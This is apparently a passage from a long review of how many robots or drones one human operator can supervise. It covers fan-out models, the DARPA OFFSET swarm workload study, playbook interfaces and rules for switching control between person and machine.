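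A higher capacity also does not guarantee better decisions. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan reported on the same four-drone task in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005). They found that management by exception gave the best results on several measures but also led drones to destroy friendly targets by mistake more often. Fan-out does not distinguish these mistakes from correct strikes, because in both cases the drone did not have to wait.

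Another reason to stay below the theoretical maximum, seven drones in the illustration, is that it would keep the operator busy for every second of her shift. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit would reduce the seven drones to just under five, before accounting for any waiting.

### The operator changes with the team

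The equations treat neglect time and interaction time as fixed, so that values measured with a small team can be applied to a large one. Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested whether this works in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. They group the measurements into three classes. Interaction efficiency covers what the operator achieves while attending to a robot, neglect efficiency covers how well the robot performs without her attention, and attention allocation efficiency covers how well she chooses which robot to attend to next. The basic fan-out equation does not include any measure of attention allocation.

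In one experiment, 12 people used two, four, six or eight robots to collect objects from a simulated maze. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying something in a camera image. After eight minutes the maze "blew up" with any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

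People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, and then the gains stopped. Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, though they reached objects deeper in the maze. They also lost clearly more robots than teams of two and four. Crandall and Cummings put fan-out between four and six, and note that the best number depends on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. An operator might reasonably run more machines if they are cheap and expendable, and fewer if people are nearby.

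Interaction time hardly changed with team size. The average differed by about two seconds between teams of two and eight robots, and the larger teams had the shorter interactions. Olsen and Wood had expected the opposite, because a larger team takes longer to review. Neglect time changed drastically. With two robots, people had little to do, so they fussed over routes and interrupted robots that were doing well enough. With eight, they left each robot alone until it reached its goal, and the goals were further away. The measured neglect time therefore depended on both how busy the operator was and what the robot could do.

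People also became worse at choosing which robot to help. Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate the best choice at each moment, and the share of choices that matched it fell as the team grew. Average neglect time does not measure this, since an operator can give every robot the right amount of attention at the wrong times.

They then tried four methods of predicting fan-out, each time using data from only one team size. One was the performance-based method from *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005), which uses both how long periods of interaction and neglect last and how well robots perform during them.

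| Method | Predicted fan-out (observed: 4 to 6) |
|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | Rose with the size of the measured team; about 4 from the team of eight |
| NT/IT + 1 | Rose almost linearly with the measured team; between 4 and 6 only from teams of six and eight |
| NT/(IT + WT) + 1 | Fairly consistent across team sizes, but too low |
| Performance during interaction and neglect | 3 from teams of two, four and eight; 5 from the team of six |

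None of the four worked consistently. A designer who tested the basic equation with two robots would have concluded that people could not manage four robots. Crandall and Cummings did better with a computer simulation that included the spread of the measurements, how long people took to choose a robot and how they tended to choose. Its predictions followed the observed trends but were slightly pessimistic. They also became less accurate as the team size moved further from the one measured, so a designer planning to go from two machines to eight would be safest testing with eight.

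Field evidence is much thinner. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports on 16 search-and-rescue missions in which teams of three or four robots of different types worked on an obstacle-filled course. One operator thought four robots would be the limit in half an hour. But safety operators were standing by, and an operator described leaving worries about the robots' safety to them. A ratio of one person to four robots can therefore leave out people whose work makes it possible.

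### Clashes, hard cases and shared work

A low average load does not prevent two machines from needing help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robot arms, gives a recent estimate for ten robots sharing one operator. The measurements come from one robot at a time. On the task that needed most help, a robot ran for 1,365 seconds and required 42 seconds of intervention, so ten would keep a person busy for about 31% of the time. On the easiest task the figure was 8.5%. The paper is careful to add that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or on waiting. Even if the 31% consisted of requests that came independently and at random, roughly one in four would find the operator already busy. (Driverless-car companies face the same calculation with a pool of staff instead of one person.)

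Machines in the same place often send requests at the same time because they share the same weather, radio link and software. When rain crosses the ridge in the valley, all four drones may request new routes within a minute, after an hour without any requests. The supervisor's average workload over that hour will look manageable, but it is a poor guide to whether they can handle all four requests at once.

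Requests also vary in difficulty. If three requests take 5, 5 and 50 seconds, the average is still 20 seconds, as in the illustration, but a machine that calls during the long one may wait nearly 50 seconds. The Carnegie Mellon thesis found that variation in interaction and neglect times can change the maximum team size even if the averages stay the same.

The order in which the operator answers robots' requests also matters. A companion paper, *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, prioritizes the tasks that let robots return to autonomous work soonest. In simulations, robots surveyed an area much faster this way than when the operator answered requests in order of arrival. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) gives the robots part of the choice by having them learn when to join the queue and when to carry on without help.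 This cut the team's idle time by up to 68% compared with a queue that every robot joined. However, a robot that tries to get through a difficult spot alone may fail, so the policy depends on estimating that risk accurately.

The budget fits even less well when machines share a task. Two robots pushing a box must move together, so an operator who corrects one must immediately correct the other. An extension of the neglect-time model adds occupied time, the part of one machine's neglect time that the operator must spend on its partners. Coordination demand is occupied time divided by neglect time. It is 0 for independent machines and 1 when the partners take up all of the neglect time. If a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds but the operator needs 30 of them to keep its partner in step, the coordination demand is 0.25.

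Fourteen volunteers tried the box task in simulation, with a simple matching game to fill any spare time. When they steered the two robots by hand, coordination demand was 1 and nobody played any of the game. Demand fell when they could give each robot a point to drive to. Demand was higher with two different kinds of robot than with two of the same kind, because unequal pushes kept turning the box.

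A second simulation used three mapping robots and three camera robots. A camera robot could mark a victim's position only from inside the mapped area. When software made each mapping robot follow a camera robot, coordination demand on the camera robots fell sharply, and participants found slightly more victims. Some participants stopped using one or two of their robots partway through, and a robot neglected in this way can make the average neglect time look excellent.

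### What the machine can do and what the operator expects

The newest fan-out model addresses the problem that Crandall and Cummings found with neglect time. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, written as a doctoral dissertation at the University of West Florida, Perkins (2025) argues that older models are too optimistic because neglect time mixes up the machine's capability, or how long it can keep working without help, with the operator's attentional strategy. An earlier paper, *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), expresses that strategy as the operator's estimate of how long the machine can work alone.

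The machines' capability sets the potential fan-out, the largest number of machines one operator can supervise under ideal conditions. Actual fan-out falls further below this limit as the mismatch grows between the operator's attention and what the machines can do.

The drones from the illustration show roughly why, although this calculation uses the older arithmetic rather than Perkins's model. Each drone can work alone for 120 seconds and needs 20 seconds of attention, so the potential fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7. If the operator trusts a drone for only 60 seconds, she returns twice as often as necessary and can manage only 60/20 + 1 = 4. If she trusts it for 180 seconds, each drone sits idle for 60 seconds before she returns, so only about five of seven drones are working at any moment. In the first case, a drone that could work alone for longer would not increase the number she can manage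 unless she also left it alone for longer.

*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes the simulations built for this research. A player directs a team of robots that fetch keys and open locks to escape from a room. In the first version, the player estimates how long each robot will work after receiving its instructions, and an on-screen countdown shows that estimate. The player cannot watch the robots continuously, which separates attending to a robot from merely having it in view. The software can calculate how long a robot will actually be busy from its speed and the distance it has to travel. The second version adds walls, traffic, queues of tasks and messages from the robots. In this version, part of a robot's self-sufficient time is projected by assuming that it takes no detours.

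In *Fan-Out Revisited*, the two most commonly used older models overestimated how many robots people kept active, and the new model was more accurate. A follow-up study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed this with less predictable robots and surroundings. It also found that only the new model's predictions stayed bounded after correction for measurement error. The new model was again significantly more accurate across the dissertation's three experiments. Perkins concludes that how far a team can grow depends on the match between capability and attention, not on greater autonomy alone.

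This seems to conflict with Crandall and Cummings, who found that the basic equation predicted too few robots when teams were small. The results probably differ because the studies timed different things. Crandall and Cummings ended the neglect time whenever the operator intervened, so it was short when operators with only two robots intervened often. If neglect time instead means how long a robot could have continued without help, using the equation means assuming that the operator will use all of that time, and the prediction is too high. Separating the two quantities explains both errors, which is a good reason to prefer the new approach.

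The validation is still limited because the same small group developed both the model and the test beds, and because any activity by a robot counts as acceptable performance. A drone that searched the wrong slope for ten minutes would count as performing acceptably throughout. The model also requires knowing how long a machine can work unaided, which is easy to calculate for a simulated robot on a straight path and much harder for a drone in mountain weather. Nobody has yet shown that the model can predict how many physical machines a trained operator can supervise over a full shift.

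All of these calculations allow many more machines when one instruction serves several of them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for commanding swarms, notes that sharing a command greatly reduces the interaction time per robot. If one 20-second order covers ten drones, each accounts for 2 seconds, and the basic equation gives 120/2 + 1 = 61 drones instead of 7. Exercises with a hundred robots depend on sharing commands in this way. Perkins extended the new model to group commands and found that they are necessary at large scale but make the operator less able to see what any one machine is doing or to redirect it.

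## How can one person direct a hundred robots?

One order can direct ten drones only if software can turn it into ten sets of instructions. The operator in the valley relied on this when she drew a box around the north slope and left the flight lines to a planner. Delegation interfaces apply the same idea to groups of machines. An operator names a goal, chooses a ready-made plan for reaching it, sets limits such as a maximum height, and leaves the rest to planning software.

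### Calling a play

Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), modelled delegation to machines on delegation between people. A supervisor and her subordinates need a shared breakdown of the job into tasks and subtasks, so that she can hand over as much of it as she likes. The drone operator might ask for a search of the whole valley, for two drones on the north slope, or for one particular line at 60 metres. On this view, a level of automation is a pattern of who does each task and who may authorise it, rather than a step on a scale.

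Their metaphor is a sports team's playbook, which Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) had already applied to uncrewed vehicles in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*. A coach can call a complicated move in two or three words because the players already know it and are allowed to adapt their own parts. A play for machines is a named, pre-planned group manoeuvre that an operator calls and adjusts instead of commanding each machine.

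The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, tried this on a large scale in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. Two contractor teams sent drones and ground robots through mock towns at Army training sites. Raytheon BBN led one team, CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics). CCAST's single operator, the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table.

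CCAST called its plays "tactics". A common one, Building surveil, sent drones to look for printed markers that stood for things like bombs, hostile fighters or useful information. Brown and Adams (2023) describe how it worked in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*. The commander pointed a hand controller at a building and picked the tactic from a menu, which filled in that building as the target. The commander could then name particular drones, name a labelled group, or leave the choice to a program called the dispatcher. The dispatcher assigned the nearest free drones with the right equipment: four with forward-facing cameras for the walls, and a fifth with a downward-facing camera for the roof.

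Each drone climbs to a randomly assigned height between 25 and 50 metres, plans its own path and flies to the building above the rooftops. The four that inspect the walls then descend, often to about 5 metres above the ground. When a drone recognises the marker for a hostile fighter, an icon appears in the commander's model town, with a ring showing how far the threat reaches. The drones fly back to where they took off, and the symbol for the tactic disappears from the display. If a drone's battery runs low before the job is done, that drone returns and the dispatcher sends a replacement.

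The commander has made one decision for five drones, and a plan prepared in advance can reduce the work further. Before the last exercise, Brown and Adams simulated missions with 12 Building surveils, which needed 60 drones. A commander could launch all 12 with one signal, call them one at a time with 12 orders, or pick every drone by hand with 60 selections. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, the second team's account, calls this command complexity. Total effort depends on how many decisions and actions a task requires. It grows in proportion to the number of robots when the operator commands each one separately, and can grow faster when the robots must coordinate closely.

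Julie Adams, an Oregon State University professor who worked on CCAST, described the same pattern in the university's podcast interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?* A commander's workload rose while they prepared a play and dropped significantly once they issued it. It hardly changed when the commander launched a whole plan, because somebody had already made the decisions. The workload stays low only while the robots do what the play assumes, because someone has to decide separately what to do about a drone that gets stuck.

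### Two commanders at Fort Campbell

Military uncrewed aircraft usually had at least one operator each at the time, according to a DARPA statement cited in *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering. In an earlier experiment under the same programme manager, a team of two had directed fifty drones. OFFSET aimed for up to 250 air and ground robots, and its swarms grew with each field exercise. The last exercise, FX-6, took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, in a mock town about 350 metres long with 43 buildings. CCAST brought 139 drones and 44 ground robots, all small commercial models costing about $750 to $3,900 each.

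Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the team's two commanders at FX-6. CCAST worked 20 shifts there, each lasting one to three and a half hours, and the researchers have workload data from 12 of them. Four of those 12 took place in a hotel conference room because of rain, and in these the commanders directed only simulated robots.

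About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate stress, fatigue and five kinds of workload (mental, visual, auditory, speech and physical) from 1 to 7. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale of 1 to 100 and combined the five workload ratings using weights that each commander supplied. The combined workload averaged 33 across all shifts, which suggests the work was fairly comfortable.

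They also estimated workload from sensors. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Software took 30 seconds of each signal at a time and calculated its average, its variability and whether it was rising or falling. Separate neural networks turned these numbers into estimates of mental, auditory, speech and physical workload. The software then combined the components, with equal weight, into an overall estimate every five seconds:

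workload = 100 × (*R* + *M*)/70.4,

where *R* is the raw estimate from the working sensors, *M* is the sum of typical values for any components that the team could not measure, and 70.4 is the highest overall value in the model that supplied them. An estimate of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. Both thresholds came from earlier work, chiefly a laboratory task that simulated supervising one remotely piloted aircraft.

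Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%, though the paper gives 3.2%) reached the overload threshold and none fell to underload. The overloads added up to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. They were brief but occurred in eight of the 12 shifts. Four shifts show how they varied.

| Shift | Robots available | Estimates in overload | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | Simulated only | 72 of 761 (9.5%) | Hotel conference room |
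| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 physical, later 30 simulated as well | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) | Visitors watching for the first 35 minutes |
| 17 November, 12:00 | 81 physical, and between 30 and 125 simulated | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) | High wind and network failures |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 physical, later 50 simulated as well | 0 of 1,046 | Two commanders, only one of them measured |

The number of robots does not explain these differences. The highest share of overload came in a hotel, with no physical robots. On 16 November, the longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander tried to work out how many robots were still active, how many were out of action and how many drones needed new batteries. The longest overload in the study, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when hardly any robots were moving. The radio network kept failing, and the commander was preparing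 orders that the system would not carry out.

These episodes fit the idea that a commander's effort depends on the decisions they have to make. They also show that a stalled system can require more decisions than a working one. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the work required constantly sending orders to individually chosen robots. In one case, the commander could not trust the dispatcher to separate simulated drones from physical ones and had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew standing among the real drones.

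### How good was the workload estimate?

The 3.1% is a rough estimate that may have missed some overloads, because the researchers did not measure visual workload. Their eye tracker did not fit under the headset, so they used a typical value throughout, which could not rise when a display became crowded. One commander had given visual workload the largest weight, 35%, and the other had given it 20%. Adams's research group has since turned to eye trackers to fill this gap, and *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) uses pupil size, blinks and eye movements.

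The noise meter failed at some point in every shift. In the five shifts with any good readings, only 21.9% of the readings were good, and the researchers replaced the rest with random values from a similar range. Speech recordings were also missing from several shifts.

Stress probably pushed the estimates in the other direction. The commander on 16 November rated stress at the maximum shortly before the visitors' demonstration, and the software at times estimated a physical overload when the commander was plainly not doing heavy physical work. A fast heartbeat caused by stress is hard to distinguish from one caused by physical effort, so stress may explain some of that morning's overload estimates, although the commander was also issuing orders at a high rate.

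The sensors and the commanders often disagreed. At 10:43 that day, the commander's ratings put the workload at 39, while the sensors put it at about 61. Either could be wrong, because busy people may underrate their workload and the sensor software was trained on a different job. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a more controlled study for the drone-delivery company Wing, used the same method and found no overload, with estimates well below 60 in every condition.

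### Blocked robots

Much of the commander's unplanned work came from congestion. A robot counted as blocked when it could not find a clear path, usually because another vehicle, a building or other obstacle was in the way. It tried again for ten seconds, restarted the search, and after three such attempts reset its planner completely. A drone repeated this until it found a path or its battery ran so low that it had to go home.

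A blocked drone hovered, which uses more power than flying to a target. Most of the drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes, so being blocked for five minutes used up a quarter to a half of a flight. Some drones could use up a battery without reaching a building. The commander could help with a Nudge, which made a drone change height slightly before looking for a new path, or could stop its tactic and give it another. Both options meant the commander was again dealing with robots more or less individually.

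The launch area made this likely from the start. DARPA deliberately kept it small, and the robots' satellite positioning could be off by up to 5 metres. Brown and Adams calculated that the area first planned for Fort Campbell would fit 192 drones and 14 ground robots at the minimum safe spacing, 34 fewer than the 240 vehicles the team then hoped to bring. Earlier exercises had shown that avoiding congestion often took twice the minimum spacing.

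Launching drones in waves is one way to reduce congestion. Brown and Adams judged that 90 seconds between waves was generally enough for one group to clear the area, and they sent the first wave to the most distant buildings. But longer gaps can cause new congestion, because drones from an early wave return just as a later one takes off.

A commander normally waited for the robots to sort out their own blockages. On 16 November, the team wanted the visitors to see the whole swarm move, so the commander intervened early, which contributed to the overloads in the first five minutes. Simulated bombs and fighters then disabled many of the robots, and the disabled drones flew home. A person with a Bluetooth device had to walk through the launch area to revive them, but for safety had to wait until many had landed. Sending out more robots faster therefore gave the commander more problems to fix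 and did not necessarily put more robots to work.

CCAST's shared network caused a different kind of blockage. The robots communicated through a central base station, which failed repeatedly for about an hour and a half on 17 November. Each restart meant restarting every vehicle. Later in that shift, some older drones began to fall out of the sky in the wind while the commander's display was not receiving their positions, and the order to bring them home had to wait until the display received them. The second team's robots used a mesh network, relaying messages to one another, so they did not depend on one base station.

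### What "supervise" meant

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", and Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers it with "Absolutely". The exercise shows that one person can start, redirect and keep rough track of a very large group of robots in a realistic place for hours at a time. That is a real achievement, but narrower than the headline suggests.

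Between 14 November and midday on the 17th, CCAST had 81 to 93 physical robots available for each shift and supplemented them with simulated ones. On 16 November the commander sent out 103 different vehicles, of which at least 12 must have been simulated. That figure counts every vehicle used, and they may not all have been moving at once. On 17 November, one commander had more than 100 robots on tasks at the same time, but all of them were simulated. The controls were the same for physical and simulated robots, but simulated robots never got blocked and always carried out their orders.

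The second team reports a larger figure in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*. At FX-6, one user controlled 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, through a gesture-based interface. Its designers were also inspired by playbooks, and wanted an operator to command hundreds of machines using only high-level orders. Two teams with different interfaces and networks therefore reached a similar scale, which makes it less likely that CCAST's result depended on its particular display. But a person commanding 174 robots could be handling each one separately or giving a few orders to groups, so we can't infer much about workload from the number alone.

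CCAST's commanders were also very well prepared. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017, and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. The team had prepared its mission plans beforehand and could test them in a simulator. Nobody measured how an ordinary soldier or firefighter would do after a week's training.

Only the commander sent orders to the robots, but crew members set out the vehicles, changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, ran the dispatcher and revived robots. Sometimes another team member decided which plan or tactic to use, and the commander confirmed the instruction and entered it. The commander launched plans, adjusted plays, cleared blockages, kept count of working robots and talked to the crew, without steering the robots or watching each one continuously. Much smaller robot teams also need this sort of help. According to *Copiloting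 Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022), an underground robot contest limited each team to five people in the staging area, including the supervisor, and lifting a single robot into place took at least two people.

Adams and colleagues mainly measured the commanders' workload, stress and fatigue. They say that the commanders completed their missions, but the goals changed from day to day. On 16 November the goal was to launch every working robot and keep activity high for half an hour. In the final shift, a commander ordered five drones to tackle a fortified target that needed several at once, and only one took off. A commander can have a moderate workload while much of the swarm achieves very little.

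The study also had no comparison group, because it did not give the same mission to one commander and then to two, or to one commander with 50 robots and then with 100. The shift with two commanders had no measured overload, but the commander who wore the sensors generally had lower workload estimates anyway, and network failures kept many robots on the ground. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines swarm size directly. In the interview, Adams was more cautious than the headlines and called the work a first step, not "a final solution".

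### Commanding the group and the single robot

Group orders take less of a supervisor's effort than individual orders, but field teams have found that supervisors need both. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a fleet for exploring tunnels whose designers at first gave the supervisor very little influence over the robots. At the team's first competition, the supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting the wrong kind of object, or the right one in the wrong place, but could do little about it. The team then added a way to send one robot to a chosen point for a closer look.

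*Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, a 2019 paper, calls this combination mixed granularity. The operator normally gives the group a goal but can command a single robot when necessary. Similarly, a commander using CCAST could name a single drone or a group, or leave the choice of drones open.

The best-known experimental evidence comes from RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag that Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues used in 2005. Players supervised up to eight robots against an opposing team. They could call plays, send robots to points by hand, or do both. Players performed best when they could do both, but they also reported a slightly higher workload.

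This supports giving operators both kinds of control, though only for teams of up to eight robots. With a hundred robots, an operator has far more to choose from when deciding which to help individually, and choosing takes time.

Software might choose some of the robots for a person to take over. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) recorded which robot a person chose to take over when there were only a few, and trained a model to predict those choices. With a larger fleet, the model then selected the robot the person would probably have picked if they could have checked them all. In a study with 12 participants, this helped people with a simulated navigation task. Because the model learns from the person's choices, it may also copy any habit of overlooking a certain kind of failure.

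Even with good selection, one person can control robots individually only occasionally. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* describes a workflow in which a person started tasks, did parts of them by hand and confirmed the results. This stopped scaling once the team added more real robots. Cables came loose and sensors failed to start, and each fault needed someone's attention. With 100 robots, even one minute of individual help per robot per hour would be more than one person could give.

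## Who decides when control passes between person and machine?

Group orders and plays don't specify when an operator should take back control of one machine, or when she should return it. Suppose the operator in the valley is flying Drone 3 with a control stick to look under some trees while the other three drones search by themselves. When the rescue helicopter calls, she turns to the radio and Drone 3 hovers. She could have pressed a button to return the drone to autonomous flight first. Or software could detect that the drone has stopped making progress and resume the search without her.

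Under adaptable automation, only the person changes the mode. Under adaptive automation, only the machine does. Under mixed initiative, either may.

### The case for each rule

The main argument for adaptable automation is that the operator has information the software lacks, such as why she has stopped over a particular tree. She also knows which mode the drone is in, because she chose it. Letting her decide fits the principle that a human should have final authority over automation. However, she has to notice that a change would help and then make it, often when she is busiest. Jiang and Odom (2018), in *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams*, cite Baker and Yanco's finding that operators rarely change modes even when doing so would improve performance.

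Adaptive automation can help an operator who is too busy to ask for help, and it saves her the effort of deciding. It can also act when the radio link fails or she falls ill. But the software relies on only a few measurements, and if it misreads them, it may change the mode at a bad moment. If she misses the change, she will believe the machine is in one mode when it is in another, an error called mode confusion. For example, she might let go of the stick expecting the drone to keep flying, when letting go now makes it stop.

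Mixed initiative lets the person and the machine each make up for what the other misses, but it also lets either one undo what the other has just done. This can lead to disputes that cannot arise under the other two rules.

In teams with several machines, initiative usually concerns goals and roles more than steering. In the early 2000s, DARPA's Mixed Initiative Control of Automa-teams programme (MICA) took this approach with teams of uncrewed combat aircraft. A later test bed for tactical teams gave its software agents a shared model of the world, which they could use to initiate changes to their own goals and roles. But most of the controlled evidence on switching comes from studies that pair one person with one robot.

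### A threshold for stepping in

Mixed initiative and adaptive automation both need a rule for when the machine should act. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes the best-known one, used in LookOut, a Microsoft research program that worked alongside an e-mail and calendar system. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want to schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft.

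The rule compares the expected value of acting with that of waiting. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants help. Each choice can turn out well or badly, so there are four outcomes, and each has a value *u*:

acting = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, not wanted)

waiting = *p* × *u*(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(wait, not wanted)

The machine should act when the first line is larger. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold. It is easier to read in terms of costs, where the cost of a mistake is how much worse it is than the right choice in the same situation:

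threshold = cost of wrong action / (cost of wrong action + cost of wrong inaction).

Suppose that taking Drone 3 from the operator when she wants to keep it has a loss of 1, and leaving it hovering when she needs help has a loss of 4. The software should take over when the probability that she needs help is above 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. At a probability of 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for taking over and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for waiting, so the software should take over even though she probably wants to keep the drone. At 0.1, the expected losses are 0.9 and 0.4, so the drone should keep hovering.

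The machine can also ask whether the user wants help. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but when the user does want help, asking is slower than helping. Horvitz therefore replaces the single threshold with two, one between waiting and asking and another between asking and acting. If asking the drone operator always does a harm of 0.2, the software should wait when the probability that she wants help is below 0.05, ask between 0.05 and 0.8, and act above 0.8. If the delay raises the harm of asking to 1 whenever she needs help, the software should switch from asking to acting at about 0.44. In an emergency, the delay can do so much harm that asking is never the best choice.

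The harm from each kind of error also depends on the user's situation. The threshold rises when she is deep in another task, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when she is rushed, because going without help she needs does more harm. A supervisor of several machines is often both absorbed and rushed. If the harm from a wrong takeover doubles to 2, the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.33, but if the harm from a missed one also doubles, to 8, the threshold returns to 0.2. A designer therefore can't use the rule to decide whether software should step in more or less readily when the operator is busy until somebody has estimated both harms.

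The rule is harder to apply to robots for two reasons. First, mistakes can do more harm. A user can close an unwanted calendar window in a second, but a drone that turns in the middle of a manoeuvre may hit a tree. Second, a robot's controller has to decide continuously, whereas LookOut made a decision about each message as the user opened it. If the controller applies the rule afresh at every moment, it will keep reversing its decision as its estimate drifts across the threshold, between 0.19 and 0.21.

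LookOut had some protection against poor guesses. If the user ignored a question, the program closed with an apology after a while, so silence counted as a refusal, as it does in management by consent. When it could not identify a day and time, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. Users could also start the service themselves or set both thresholds. Horvitz presents these as design principles drawn from building the system, and the paper reports no experiment comparing users with and without them.

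### A controller that measures progress

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) presents a controller for a small wheeled robot that has two modes. In teleoperation, a person drives the robot with a joypad, while in autonomy the person clicks a point on a map and the robot drives there. Either the person or the controller can change the mode at any time, so the system meets Jiang and Arkin's strict test, which requires that each party be able to seize the initiative from the other.

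The controller does not estimate what the person wants. It compares the robot's progress with that of an ideal robot. A second copy of the navigation software, called the expert, runs alongside the real one with a clean map that contains no unexpected obstacles and no sensor noise. It continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The raw error is the expert's speed minus the robot's actual speed:

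*e*ₜ = *s*(expert) − *s*(robot).

A brief stop should not trigger a switch, so the controller smooths the error over time:

*E*ₜ = 0.06 *e*ₜ + 0.94 *E*ₜ₋₁.

Each new reading counts for 6% of the smoothed error. The robot can't change speed by more than 0.1 metres per second at once, so 0.1 is the largest possible error. If a robot that has been keeping pace stops suddenly, the smoothed error passes 0.07 after 20 readings.

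Chiou and colleagues chose the values 0.06 and 0.07 by replaying recordings from an earlier experiment in which only people could switch control. These values produced the switches that best matched the people's, with a penalty for every switch that nobody had made. The threshold therefore reflects those people's habits and whatever drawbacks of switching they had in mind. It is also the same in both directions, although taking control from an idle driver may have very different consequences from handing it to a distracted one.

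The first version of the controller switched modes whenever the smoothed error passed 0.07 metres per second. In a small pilot it switched so often that Chiou and colleagues called it intrusive and impractical. The second version uses fuzzy logic, in which an error can be partly "medium" and partly "large". It switches when the error is large and the robot is not reversing, on the assumption that a reversing driver is trying to get out of a tight spot. Under the published definitions, an error becomes more "large" than "medium" at about 0.074 metres per second, barely above the old threshold, so the exception for reversing may matter more than the fuzzy logic. After either the person or the controller switches modes, the controller restarts its error calculation and cannot switch again for a couple of seconds.

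### From a simulated maze to real offices

Chiou and colleagues tested this second version twice. In a simulated arena of 11 by 13.5 metres, people drove a robot from one end to the other and back, passing through one zone that put the robot at a disadvantage and another that put the driver at a disadvantage. In the robot's case, artificial noise in the laser scanner made its own navigation worse. In the driver's case, the driver had to judge whether pairs of drawn 3D objects were identical or mirror images, with instructions to put this ahead of driving.

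Sixteen people did the task under mixed initiative and again when only the controller could switch. For the adaptable rule, Chiou and colleagues used the same people's results from an experiment seven months earlier.

The second test used a real robot in a corridor and offices at the University of Birmingham, set up as a search after a disaster. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the simulation, each drove under three conditions: teleoperation only, switching by the person, and switching by either the person or the robot. They visited three places in turn and looked for a hazard sign and a stuffed animal, which was either a meerkat representing a living victim or a teddy bear representing a dead one. After each, they marked what they had found on a paper floor plan. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces confused the laser, and one office had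 weak Wi-Fi.

The averages come from the journal version, *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (2021). Workload is the NASA-TLX score.

| Experiment | Who could switch | Driving time (seconds) | Workload | Mode switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 16 people | Person only | 418.5 | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulation | Controller only | 392.3 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulation | Either | 374.2 | 33.2 | 13.6, of which 1.3 by the controller |
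| Real robot, 12 people | Nobody (teleoperation) | 366.3 | 38.9 | None |
| Real robot | Person only | 327.9 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Real robot | Either | 349.5 | 29.9 | 15.1, of which 3.4 by the controller |

In the simulation, mixed initiative was fastest and the adaptable rule was slowest, and all the differences in time were statistically significant. People also finished the object task sooner when the controller could switch. They took 34.5 seconds under mixed initiative and 33.2 seconds when only the controller could switch, compared with 40 seconds when they did all the switching. They took 34 seconds when they had no robot to drive.

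The comparison with the adaptable rule is weak because people did the adaptable runs first, so they had already driven the same arena and practised the same kind of puzzle before they used the controller. Chiou and colleagues argue that practice at choosing when to switch cannot explain the gain in the controller-only runs, where people could not switch. But people could still have become better at driving and at the shape-rotation puzzles.

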